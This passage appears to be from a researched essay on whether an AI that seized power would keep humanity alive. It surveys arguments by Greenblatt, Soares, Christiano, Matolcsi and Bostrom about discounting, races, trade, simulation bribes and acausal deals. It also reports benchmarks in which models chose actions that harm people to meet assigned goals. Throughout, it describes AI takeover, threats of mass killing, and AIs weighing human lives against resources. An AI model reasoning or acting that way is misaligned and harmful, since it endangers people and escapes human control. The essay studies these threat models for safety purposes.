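These shares assume that the AI cares as much about resources it will use in a billion years as about resources it can use now. An AI that discounts the future gives less weight to anything that comes later. Suppose it discounts at 5% a year, so that it values something a year away at 1/1.05 of the same thing today. If sparing people pushes all its plans back by a month, their total value falls to

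1.05^(−1/12) ≈ 0.9959

of what it was. The AI loses about 0.4%, or one part in 250. For a patient AI, the same month costs one part in 66 billion, which is about 270 million times less.

Even a much lower discount rate could matter. Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than one part in a million of value from a month's delay. That threshold is only 0.0012% a year. At any rate above about two parts in 10 billion a year, the AI loses more from discounting than from the lost galaxies. The claim that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people therefore requires it to be extraordinarily patient or to have a reason to spare them that outweighs the extra loss.

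Impatience also changes what the AI wants. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, anything more than 500 years away is worth less than a ten-billionth of what it would be worth today, so distant galaxies hardly count. The AI would care mainly about what it could do in the next few decades with the Solar System, and perhaps with Earth alone.

However, such an impatient AI has less reason to take over. A takeover that needed ten years of preparation would lose 39% of its value before it brought any benefit. Redwood Research makes this point and adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals from humans. Impatience therefore makes a takeover less likely, although an impatient AI that did take over would give up more by sparing people.

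### Rivals in a race

An AI can lose a great deal by pausing for a month, even if the delay would lose AIs as a group almost nothing. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size, each doubling every month, and will eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If neither pauses, each gets half. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, its rival becomes twice as large, and the one that paused ends up with a third of the resources, losing a sixth of the total. Even a two-day pause would lose it more than 1% of the total, about ten billion times the trillionth that a lone AI would lose.

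If both paused for the same month, each would still get half, and the total would shrink by only one part in 66 billion. The large loss comes from their failure to agree. Greenblatt therefore lists a race as an exception only where the AIs cannot coordinate effectively and keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. An AI with no wish to grow could stay out of the race, but other AIs that wanted to expand quickly would still do so unless someone reached an agreement with them or fought them.

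Christiano considered conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Their disagreement affects the estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity. If one AI wins outright within days, the competition ends before it has to decide what to do with Earth, and the low estimates apply again. If several remain evenly matched while they industrialise the planet, each has a strong reason not to slow down.

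### While Earth is most of what the AI has

A fixed percentage of the available energy could leave people starving or living in luxury, depending on when the AI sets it aside. If people received 0.01% of the 12 trillion watts that humanity now controls, they would have 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power the bodies of 12 million people. If the AI later captured all of the Sun's output, the same share would give people 200,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

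Shortly after a takeover, an AI might have little beyond what people have already built, and supporting today's population takes a substantial part of that. Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, equal to about 7% of the power humanity controls. Farming occupies about a third of Earth's land, and homes and towns would need about another 4% even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. People also use almost all the raw materials the economy now produces. Raising the living standards of the billions who are poor compared with people in rich countries would take an even larger share, unless material production grew very quickly.

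How far supporting people would set the AI back depends on how fast it can grow. Suppose it takes over an economy with 100 units of industry and people need 30 of them, leaving 70 for its own expansion. If that industry doubles every year, it will always be 30% smaller than it would have been otherwise, so the AI will reach any given size about six months late. By Ord's rate, it would lose about 0.09 billionths of its eventual resources. Even if people needed 90 units, the AI would be 3.3 years late and lose about 0.6 billionths. If its industry doubled only every 20 years, supporting people with 30 units would delay it by about ten years, and it would lose nearly 2 billionths.

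Even if supporting humans were a heavy burden at the start, a patient AI without rivals would lose only a small share of its resources in the end. An AI with a 5% discount rate would lose about 2.5% from the six-month delay. In a race against an otherwise equal rival that supported nobody, the AI would start with 70 units to the rival's 100 and end up with 41% of the resources instead of half.

The example also assumes people's needs stay at 30 units forever. If their numbers or living standards rose as fast as the AI's industry grew, they would keep using 30% of it, and growth would never make that share small.

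## Self-interested reasons to keep people alive or to remove them

An AI that gives human welfare no weight would not give up even a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive unless it got something in return. It might benefit from people's work, or be rewarded by someone else who wanted them to survive. It might also gain by getting rid of them.

### Trade and the cost of upkeep

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. The gain depends on what each party gives up to make a thing. Suppose an AI and a human town both use solar panels and cables, and they agree to swap one panel for three cables.

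| | Hours to make a panel | Hours to make a cable | Gets from the swap | Hours to make that alone | Hours spent with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 1 | 3 cables | 3 | 1 |
| Town | 10 | 2 | 1 panel | 10 | 6 |

The AI makes both panels and cables faster than the town. But in the time each needs to make one panel, the town could make five cables and the AI only one. The swap therefore saves the AI two hours and the town four. Any price between one and five cables per panel would leave both better off.

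This calculation assumes that both traders survive and keep their land and energy. Suppose the townspeople work 60 hours a week to make 30 cables, which they sell for ten panels. The AI spends 10 hours making the panels but saves the 30 hours it would have spent making the cables, so it gains 20 hours a week. If the town's land and energy could run the AI's machines for another 40 hours a week, the AI would gain more by taking them than by trading. This would be true even if the town gave it the cables for free, since that would save it only 30 hours. If the land and energy could run its machines for only 15 hours, it would gain more by trading. Under comparative advantage, people's work is always worth buying at some price, but that price may be too low to pay for their food.

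Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that the horses still around after they stopped being useful are there because some people like them. He thinks cows have done better because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to turn the matter in people into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment.

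Trade could still protect people for a while. An AI with few robots would need human workers to run mines and power stations, though each new robot would reduce that need. Greenblatt suggests in Redwood Research's notes that the AI might also want human allies during a transition. Shulman objected in the comments on Soares's post that people might also be valuable to an AI for science. That interest could last longer, although a small population or a set of brain scans might satisfy it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence has no practical reason to keep its word once nobody can punish it. If so, promises made in the early period would not help much either.

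### People as a threat

Soares gives a second reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone, which would apply even if it had no use for their resources. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure secure against whatever they built next, and much easier than running a surveillance system that clever people were trying to defeat.

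Shulman replied that the AI police needed to guard people would require very few resources. They would be more copies of the software and robots that an AI society used everywhere else, and they could also run people's habitat and control its technology. Christiano, in the same discussion, thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and that humanity would then have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it serious inconvenience.

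The AI that Soares describes would not spare people just because guarding them takes few resources. If it gains nothing from their survival, it will choose whichever of killing and guarding uses fewer resources, and killing people ends the need to guard them. But if the two differ by less than a trillionth of its resources, any benefit from people's survival worth more than a trillionth would reverse the choice. The figures from Shulman and Christiano therefore matter for an AI that has some other reason to spare people, because they imply that the threat people pose adds almost nothing to the resources needed to keep them alive.

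The guards would at least have to keep people from building advanced AI. How much else they controlled would affect whether people had room to live well or lived as if in a well-run prison.

### Deaths during the seizure of power

The claim that guarding people would take few resources assumes that the AI already controls the world. While it is still fighting for control, killing people may be the quickest way to win. Greenblatt thinks that the seizure of power could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because a weak AI would find it harder to secure victory without killing. For example, Christiano suggests that a weak AI might threaten mass killing to make people back down and then carry out the threat, or that it might be unable to ensure that people were harmless while they were alive.

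Suppose a weak AI has a 90% chance of success if it kills as few people as it can, and a 95% chance if it kills most of them. Killing most people is then worth 5% of everything it hopes to win. Sparing them after a secure victory would probably take up less than a billionth of that. A reason to spare people that was just strong enough to outweigh a billionth would be 50 million times too weak to outweigh 5%. A much stronger AI, with at least a 99.9999% chance of success either way, could gain at most one part in a million by killing.

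An AI may also kill many people if its takeover attempt fails, or if it gains only partial control and tries to make its position safer. If many AIs are out of human control, at least one is more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic. Greenblatt notes that safety measures could therefore save lives even if they did not ultimately prevent a takeover. He guesses that, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The actual death toll could be far above or below that average, and no past event can help calibrate the estimate.

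### Selling people to aliens

Other parties might want people to survive and offer an AI something in return for preserving them. In the simplest case, which needs no unusual theory, the AI scans people's brains before its industry kills them and stores the scans. As it expands, it meets an alien civilisation that feels sorry for lost species and offers it matter or energy for the scans.

Soares called this plausible, but he did not count it as sparing people. Their bodies would die, and their later lives would depend on what the buyers wanted. Stored scans would use so few of the AI's resources that it would keep people alive only if aliens would pay noticeably more for a living population than for copies.

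The aliens making the trade would also have to care about humans in particular. One reader of Redwood Research's notes thought this was the main obstacle, since many kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion contented beings of some other sort. That reader put the chance that trade with aliens, in all its forms, would motivate an AI to keep people around at 5 to 10%. Greenblatt is more hopeful because keeping humans alive would take so few resources. If there are many civilisations, a tiny fraction of them could provide enough, even if the rest preferred to use their wealth for other things.

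### Rewards for a lenient AI in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that the buyers could be people whose own history had gone better. The scheme runs as follows:

1. In some history, people build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and they settle a large part of the universe.
2. They simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over.
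3. Whenever an AI takes over inside a simulation, they watch what it does. The approved behaviour is to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. The AI must also alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
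5. An AI that complies receives ten planets in the real universe. One that doesn't can expect, at best, a computer to run on.
6. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth cannot rule out that it is one of the simulated ones, so it complies as well.

Suppose the AI wants paperclips, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation. By sparing Earth it gains ten planets if it is in one, and loses one planet if it is not. It should therefore spare Earth if

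10*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If sparing people cost the AI more than one planet because it delayed its expansion, the simulators would have to offer more than ten. Matolcsi thinks they could afford to.

The AI could go on to conquer the rest of the universe. The more it conquered, the less likely it would think it was that anyone was simulating so much, and eventually it would be nearly sure that it was real. By then it would no longer be able to harm people, because it would have changed its own code.

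Matolcsi's proposed rewards favour letting people live freely on Earth over merely keeping them alive. He would give the AI the full ten planets only if it left people alone, and he would reduce the reward in proportion to the number it killed while taking over. Leaving some people permanently alive and free would earn two planets, as would preserving people only as running copies. The deductions would not prevent a violent takeover because, as Matolcsi accepts, an AI would give up a few planets for a better chance of winning the universe.

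He also accepts that the AI might ignore the argument. Many people who are shrewd in practical politics would never act on the idea that they live in a simulation, and an AI might think the same way. The AI might also want something that decent simulators would refuse to provide.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem. An AI that had killed everyone could run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring people. If AIs win far more often than people do, they could run far more simulations. Matolcsi replied that the scheme's main demand on resources is the rewards, and that the AI would have to offer more than humanity does. Some people would give many planets to save Earth, which is more than an AI would give if it saw Earth as one planet's worth of paperclips.

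### Cooperation without contact

Matolcsi regards his proposal as basically a form of acausal trade. In acausal trade, two agents each do something the other wants, even though they can never communicate or affect each other. Each cooperates because it predicts that the other will cooperate only if it does.

People and AIs might trade even if they control different branches of history. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events keep splitting the world into branches, all of them real. People may control the future in some branches and AIs in the rest. Where people are in control, they could turn a few of their planets into paperclips, on the understanding that paperclip-making AIs spare Earth in the branches the AIs control. The AIs would get more paperclips across all the branches, and Earth would survive in more of them. Both sides would gain because many people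 care far more about saving the first planet than about adding one more to billions.

The price depends on how much weight the human branches have. Let *w* be the share of the total weight in which people win, and let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI loses by sparing them. If the winners have similar resources in every branch, people must pay at least

*c* × (1 − *w*) / *w*

of what they own to make the deal worthwhile for the AI. The table applies this to two possible losses, a month's delay (about one part in 66 billion) and a full billionth.

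| Share of branches that people win | Payment for a month's delay | Payment for a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One part in 7 billion | One part in 110 million |
| 1 in a million | One part in 66,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 15% | Ten times everything they own |

Soares thinks people may win in only a very small share of branches. Giving humanity a 20% chance can reflect uncertainty about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, rather than a belief that people win in 20% of branches. It may be so hard that civilisations like ours nearly always fail, or easy enough that they nearly always succeed. If winning takes as much luck as 75 coin tosses all landing heads, people win in one branch out of 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². By Ord's estimates that is roughly the number of stars within reach, so the survivors would have to give up everything they had to buy the losers a single star.

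Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that chance has more influence than this, since random events decide who is born. If one researcher's career lowers the risk of a takeover by one part in 10 billion, the chance events behind that person's birth must matter at least that much. The argument is loose, as they acknowledged, because it mixes uncertainty about the world with the actual weight of branches. Soares agreed that much could differ between branches that split 50 years ago, but doubted that luck in the last few years could have saved a civilisation as unprepared as he thought ours was. Even at one branch in 10 billion, the trade would take a great deal of resources, as the bottom row of the table shows.

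### Who would pay, and for whom

The survivors offering the trade do not have to be closely related to the people they save. Matolcsi would count any civilisation similar enough to ours to come up with the same scheme, including one whose history diverged 200 years ago. But the earlier the split, the more lost populations the survivors have to choose from, and the less they may care about any one of them. Soares adds that they would face rival bidders, such as an AI in another branch that might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips if the paperclip maximiser would make one planet's worth of staples.

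The survivors might also be unwilling to give up the resources. Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, argued that nobody alive today can commit them to doing so, just as an adult would ignore a childhood promise to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep the promise if it covered only one part in 100 million of his money. Dai was not persuaded, because that fraction may feel much larger to people who have found a valuable use for every planet. A small minority could still fund the scheme with its own resources if the rest allowed it.

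A broader version resembles insurance. Many species, most of them alien, would each agree to pay for the others if it survived and they didn't. In the same discussion, Soares expected the premiums to be high because the members' failures would have common causes. He also thought that survivors might prefer to simulate the lost species themselves instead of paying a distant AI to keep it alive. The simulation might comfort the survivors, but it wouldn't change what happened on Earth.

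Soares later conceded part of the argument to Matolcsi. He had doubted that simulators could tell AIs that really existed from those that only might have. He came to accept that they could watch for a species in their own territory that was about to launch a dangerous AI, and that such an AI should take their offer. But he thought this made the simulation unnecessary, because the aliens could show themselves, buy the people for one star and add a second star as profit. On this view, the outcome depends on what the aliens want, and Soares expected it to be strange more often than nice.

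The AI would also have to respond to distant rewards. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that agents who reason acausally do not necessarily end up with more resources than others. Competition may therefore not produce such agents. Matolcsi's simulations are partly meant for an AI that cares only about the effects of its own acts, since it could still hope to receive the ten planets itself.

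### Bostrom's cosmic host

An AI might also behave well because it expected to join, or be judged by, a society much older and more powerful than itself. The draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate all of existence. The host could consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are so many ways one could. Our world may be a simulation, the universe may be infinite, or there may be many universes.

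The host could influence places it cannot physically reach. If it controls something that a distant AI cares about, it could treat that thing well or badly depending on how it predicts the AI will act. An AI that understands this has a reason to do what the host wants. The AI might also come within the host's physical reach later. Members of the host might predict one another's choices in the same way and so arrive at shared norms. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to follow such norms as far as self-interest supports them, but thinks it would need moral motives to follow them further.

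It is much less clear that the norms would protect people. A good member of Bostrom's cosmic society is cooperative and respects what the host wants. The host might want humans to live freely, or it might care about them only as the builders of a superintelligence. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their designers' intentions. If such AIs tended to end up with the same goal, the host might welcome another of them, even a resource-hungry one. If their goals tended to conflict, it might prefer that people kept control of what they built. Bostrom mainly argues that people should build an AI that fits in with the host, and he warns against caring only about human welfare. An AI that took this advice would be careful not to offend the host, which would help people only if the host wanted them treated well.

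### Payments and threats against people

Someone might also reward an AI for destroying Earth. Suppose the AI assigns a 12% chance to being in a simulation whose owners would give it ten planets for sparing Earth, and a 3% chance to being in one whose owners would give it ten planets for destroying Earth. Sparing Earth then gains it 1.2 planets on average and loses it 0.3, a net gain of 0.9. In the remaining 85% of cases, sparing Earth loses it one planet, Earth itself, which is an average loss of 0.85. The gain is slightly larger, so the AI spares Earth. If the chance of hostile simulators were 4%, the gain would fall to 0.8 and the loss to 0.84, and the AI would take the planet.

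Payments to spare people would probably be more common than payments to kill them. People who survived would have an obvious reason to reward mercy towards people, but it is hard to see who would spend planets on having a powerless population killed. Greenblatt suggests extortion as one possible motive. If some civilisation cares about humans, its enemies could pay an AI to threaten humans, and the result would probably be worse than death. He estimates about an 8% chance of mass deaths and a 4% chance of extinction from an AI that actively wants to kill or drastically alter people, whether for this reason or because of goals left over from its training.

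Soares holds that a capable agent would refuse threats, because giving in invites more of them. Matolcsi designed his scheme with this in mind, so that a simulated AI would always be better off for having existed, even if it turned the offer down. If powerful agents do ignore threats and accept rewards, extortion fails and offering rewards for protecting people still works. But agents choose their policies before they know everything about one another, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that the best choice at that stage can lead to a conflict that leaves both sides worse off. Someone might then carry out a failed threat against people who had no part in the dispute.

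## Whether an AI would care a little, and whether a little is enough

A patient AI without rivals would probably lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing humanity. Payment from outside parties could make up for that loss, and so could the AI's own concern for people, even if it were slight. The argument that slight concern would protect people has three premises:

1. An AI that learned from human data and human feedback probably gives people some weight.
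2. That weight attaches to something close to what people want.
3. A small weight is enough, because sparing people takes so few resources.

The argument depends on all three premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### Whether an AI would give people any weight

Christiano starts from how people behave. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says most societies would spend far more than that on things they care about only a little, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

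Christiano developed the case in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). The post argues that wanting a universe full of many kinds of flourishing beings is a feature of human values, which other minds need not share. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weak, existing creatures get what they want. He puts humanity's share above a millionth. Humans are the only example we have of minds this intelligent, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

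Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which gives kindness many chances to appear. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 equally weighted preferences that formed independently, and each had a 1% chance of being a wish to help existing creatures. The chance that at least one of them is such a wish is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

and that one preference would carry a thousandth of the total weight, a billion times more than a trillionth. But if each preference had only a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the result would fall to about 0.1%. If all the preferences stood or fell together, having 1,000 of them would be no better than having one. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Christiano says he has no idea under what conditions evolution or training produces kindness. He does think that such small amounts of it would hardly affect an AI's performance, so training would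 have little reason to remove them.

Soares, by contrast, thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. He means concern that would survive after the AI had become as capable as possible and reflected on its own values. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people come to care a little about all sorts of ideas they encounter, but they suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if a young AI shared it, they would mostly expect the AI to lose such concerns as it modified itself.

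By Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents of history, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. An AI's history would be so different that Yudkowsky gives it almost no chance of ending up kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated influences each made humans kinder, other minds probably have some of their own. AI developers, for instance, train models to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. He concedes that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. This continued training could eliminate the AI's kindness, but only if being kind made it do worse in training.

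A takeover would be evidence about the AI's values. One reader of Redwood Research's notes gave only a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with concern strong and accurate enough to save people. The reader argued that such concern would require alignment to go very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. Greenblatt replied that ordinary commercial training could produce slight concern for people without serious work on alignment. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would be kind enough to want people kept alive. A takeover would be strong evidence that an AI lacks even slight concern if such concern requires solving most of the alignment problem, but only weak evidence if it is a by-product of learning from people.

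An AI might also start out kind and reason its way out of kindness. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the 2023 discussion, expects the idea of kindness to break down when a very powerful mind examines it closely. Such a mind might see no reason to favour the creatures that happen to exist over better ones it could create, and Habryka suspects he would reach that view himself. Another commenter objected that an AI with any kindness would steer its development away from results it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the AI might be content with where its reflection led, even if he was horrified.

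### What current models do when people are in the way

Researchers can at least test whether today's models give up something for others. The test has to involve choices, because a model can express concern without acting on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that most studies ask models what they would prefer without making them face the consequences. Its own experiments tested preferences between tasks and required twenty models to perform the tasks they chose.

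*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in charge of a business. In each scenario, one option achieved the model's assigned goal but harmed people, and the other was safe but did less for the goal. In a farming scenario, for example, the option that met the target for crop yields injured some of the workers. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, avoided the harmful option 7% of the time, GPT-4o 44%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, GPT-5 about 88% and Claude Sonnet 4 96%. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones.

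The models could recognise harm, since their ratings of it matched people's, but they differed in how much it affected their choices. Every model became more cautious when the scenario harmed 15% of the people involved instead of 5%. Several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became more willing to cause harm when the gain was larger. A prompt stressing the importance of the goal sharply lowered some models' safety scores.

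Even a high score is hard to interpret. Simhi and colleagues also ran scenarios in which the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to achieve its goal despite the damage in only 13% of these, so its 96% score may partly reflect a reluctance to damage anything. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way. The models in these scenarios also had nothing to gain from human extinction and no power to cause it.

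Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied how one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, weighs a goal against a harm when it can keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to build a scale for each. They then tried to predict its choices with a simple sum, in which a more important goal pushed the model towards harm and a more severe harm pushed it towards refusal. The sum explained over half of the variation in choices they had not used to fit it. In this model, then, avoiding harm behaves like a consideration that a sufficiently important goal can outweigh.

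They also found that a low rate of harmful acts may be weak evidence of concern. The model caused harm less often when it had to work through a simulated environment, such as a mailbox it had to search for the relevant facts. This was mostly because it never reached the point of either harming someone or refusing to.

A model can also act to protect others more often than it expresses concern for them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) put models in the role of researchers and recorded how they treated their subjects, which were other AI models rather than people. Anthropic's Claude expressed concern for the subjects' welfare 45% of the time and acted to protect them 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT expressed concern 21% of the time and acted 36% of the time. Kimi, a Chinese model, expressed concern 22% of the time and acted 20% of the time, and Google's Gemini did essentially neither.

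The training method seems to matter too. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether AI agents consider animal welfare when they make bookings. It cites Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on people's ratings of chat responses did not reliably carry over to new situations, whereas training on synthetic documents affected a model's behaviour both in conversation and when it acted as an agent.

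These results make it believable that training can give a model far more than a trillionth of concern for others. They are much weaker evidence about an AI with absolute power, because Soares and Habryka object that this concern would change as the AI became more capable.

### Concern for the wrong thing

Suppose an AI does give people some weight. Let *A* be the value of an outcome by its main goal, *H* the value of the outcome by people's own standards, and *ε* a very small number. The hopeful picture is an AI that maximises

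*A* + *εH*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that partly instilling human values would not produce an AI that gives those values a little weight alongside its other goals. It would be more likely to produce one that gives a little weight to a similar set of values that leaves out or distorts something important. Increasing that weight would then give people more of the wrong thing.

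The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggests that if *H̃* counted the years people lived but not their freedom, such an AI would spend everything it set aside for people on longer lives, and freedom would fall to its lowest possible level wherever the two competed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. They do not expect this outcome, because anyone skilled enough to give an AI all the other values could probably include this one too.

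The AI's concern for people would also interact with its other preferences. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change people. Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" could mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it valued all animals nearly as much as people, it might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

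Other kinds of interest in humanity might not lead an AI to keep people alive. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI drawn to interesting minds could use the same matter to build more interesting ones. An AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains in amber, or just keep a record of how people's atoms were arranged.

Christiano thinks this makes helping others sound much harder than it is. When creatures hate the help they are offered, the person offering it would normally try something else. An ordinarily kind person would ask them, learn that they did not want to die, and not kill them. Respecting others' preferences often means letting them run their own lives, which does not require a complete theory of what is good for them.

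Soares replied that he was less worried about help people would reject at once than about an AI leading them, through changes they accepted one by one, to a result they would have rejected at the start. This could happen because people's preferences are not very consistent. He also asked whether an AI devoted to satisfying preferences would let a baby grow up. He thinks a good result probably requires something like coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI could care about people's preferences in many ways without working this out.

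Another commenter suggested that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species by helping it could leave it alone. This is a strong reply to Soares's examples, most of which involve an AI giving people great power or managing their development, but it works only if the AI's concern makes it cautious about interfering. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought AIs might well absorb such an attitude from human culture, as respect for the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. An AI with this attitude would not want to create humans if there were none, and it would treat intelligent octopuses the same way it treats humans. It would leave people alone because they were already there. Habryka's worry about replacing people with better creatures would therefore not apply, unless the AI's attitude changed on reflection.

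Greenblatt defended a similar view in the comments on his notes. He doubted that if humans controlled the future and met aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, humans would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. A critic asked him to imagine a planet of conscious beings who believed they were morally required to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them all into paperclips, including their children. Many humans would want to intervene, by force if necessary. The example suggests that humans respect others' preferences less when those preferences seem monstrous, and an AI might find some ordinary human preference equally objectionable.

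The argument from messy preferences also makes bad preferences more likely. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of a taste for watching its enemies suffer or for exercising arbitrary power. The commenter might prefer death to the result, from a purely selfish point of view. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily want things for people that they would not want themselves; he was only denying that it would be indifferent. Greenblatt makes the narrower point that an AI with some odd plan for the Earth, such as making it as beautiful as possible by its own standards, could still keep people alive somewhere else, since that would take so few resources.

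The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

### Why a small weight may buy nothing

Even an accurate concern for people might not protect them, because a weight in an AI's objective is different from a share of its resources. Suppose an AI divides 100 units between its own goal, which gets *a*, and people, who get *h*. It gives people a weight of 1%. If value rises in proportion to resources, it maximises

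0.99*a* + 0.01*h*

Each unit it moves to people loses 0.99 and gains 0.01, so it keeps all 100. Now suppose that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, however much there was before. The AI then maximises

0.99 ln *a* + 0.01 ln *h*

and the best division is 99 units for its own goal and one for people. In this formula, people's share of the resources always equals their weight, so a weight of a trillionth would buy them a trillionth of everything. In the proportional formula, any weight below 50% buys nothing.

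A commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrated the same objection with fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that gave up one galaxy out of billions to save the Earth would still lose a hundred billion stars. The commenter concluded that a little concern is not enough by default, and that Greenblatt was assuming some extra feature of the AI's values that would make it enough.

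Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he meant enough to make the AI spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. He agreed that an AI could have a weaker preference for human survival that the value of a galaxy would outweigh, and that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. But he thinks the stronger kind of concern is natural, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This answer makes the third premise nearly true by definition, but it makes the first harder to defend, because the first now requires the stronger kind of concern.

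In the discussion under Redwood Research's notes, the reader who was sceptical about training gave an example of how much an AI would have to care about humans. The reader imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion units, as much as it would gain from 8 million stars. The reader thought this would be enough to make the AI slow its expansion and save everyone.

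Ord's figures suggest otherwise. A year's delay loses three galaxies with at least 150 billion stars in total, so 8 million stars are worth a delay of no more than 28 minutes. A month's delay would lose at least 12.5 billion stars, so the AI would accept it only if it valued each person's life at more than one and a half stars. Most people would think a life worth far more than that, but this would be a very strong preference for an AI that could make full use of every star for its main goal, even though the month's delay would lose only one part in 66 billion of its resources.

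The result would change if additional stars added less and less to the AI's main goal, or if the AI could run out of uses for them. Otherwise, the AI would leave people room only if it valued them more than the stars it would lose, however small a fraction of the total those stars were.

An AI could care enough about preserving the Earth and still fail to act on that preference. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities, even ones that need very few resources, because each takes some attention. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it. A commenter worried about AIs that choose with some randomness. Suppose a model picks "preserve the Earth" one time in ten when someone asks it for a quick choice. If preserving the Earth took ten steps and the model chose afresh at each one, its chance of completing them all would be one in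 10 billion. An AI that could stick to its decisions would avoid this problem, and a very capable one probably could.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Several people have given numerical estimates of what would happen to humanity after an AI takeover. These estimates are judgements, because there are no past takeovers to draw data from. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it.

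He estimates an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either from their own concern or from trade with outside parties. When a commenter asked how much each source contributed, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from concern. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or in a race. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have such a motivation and it is enough.

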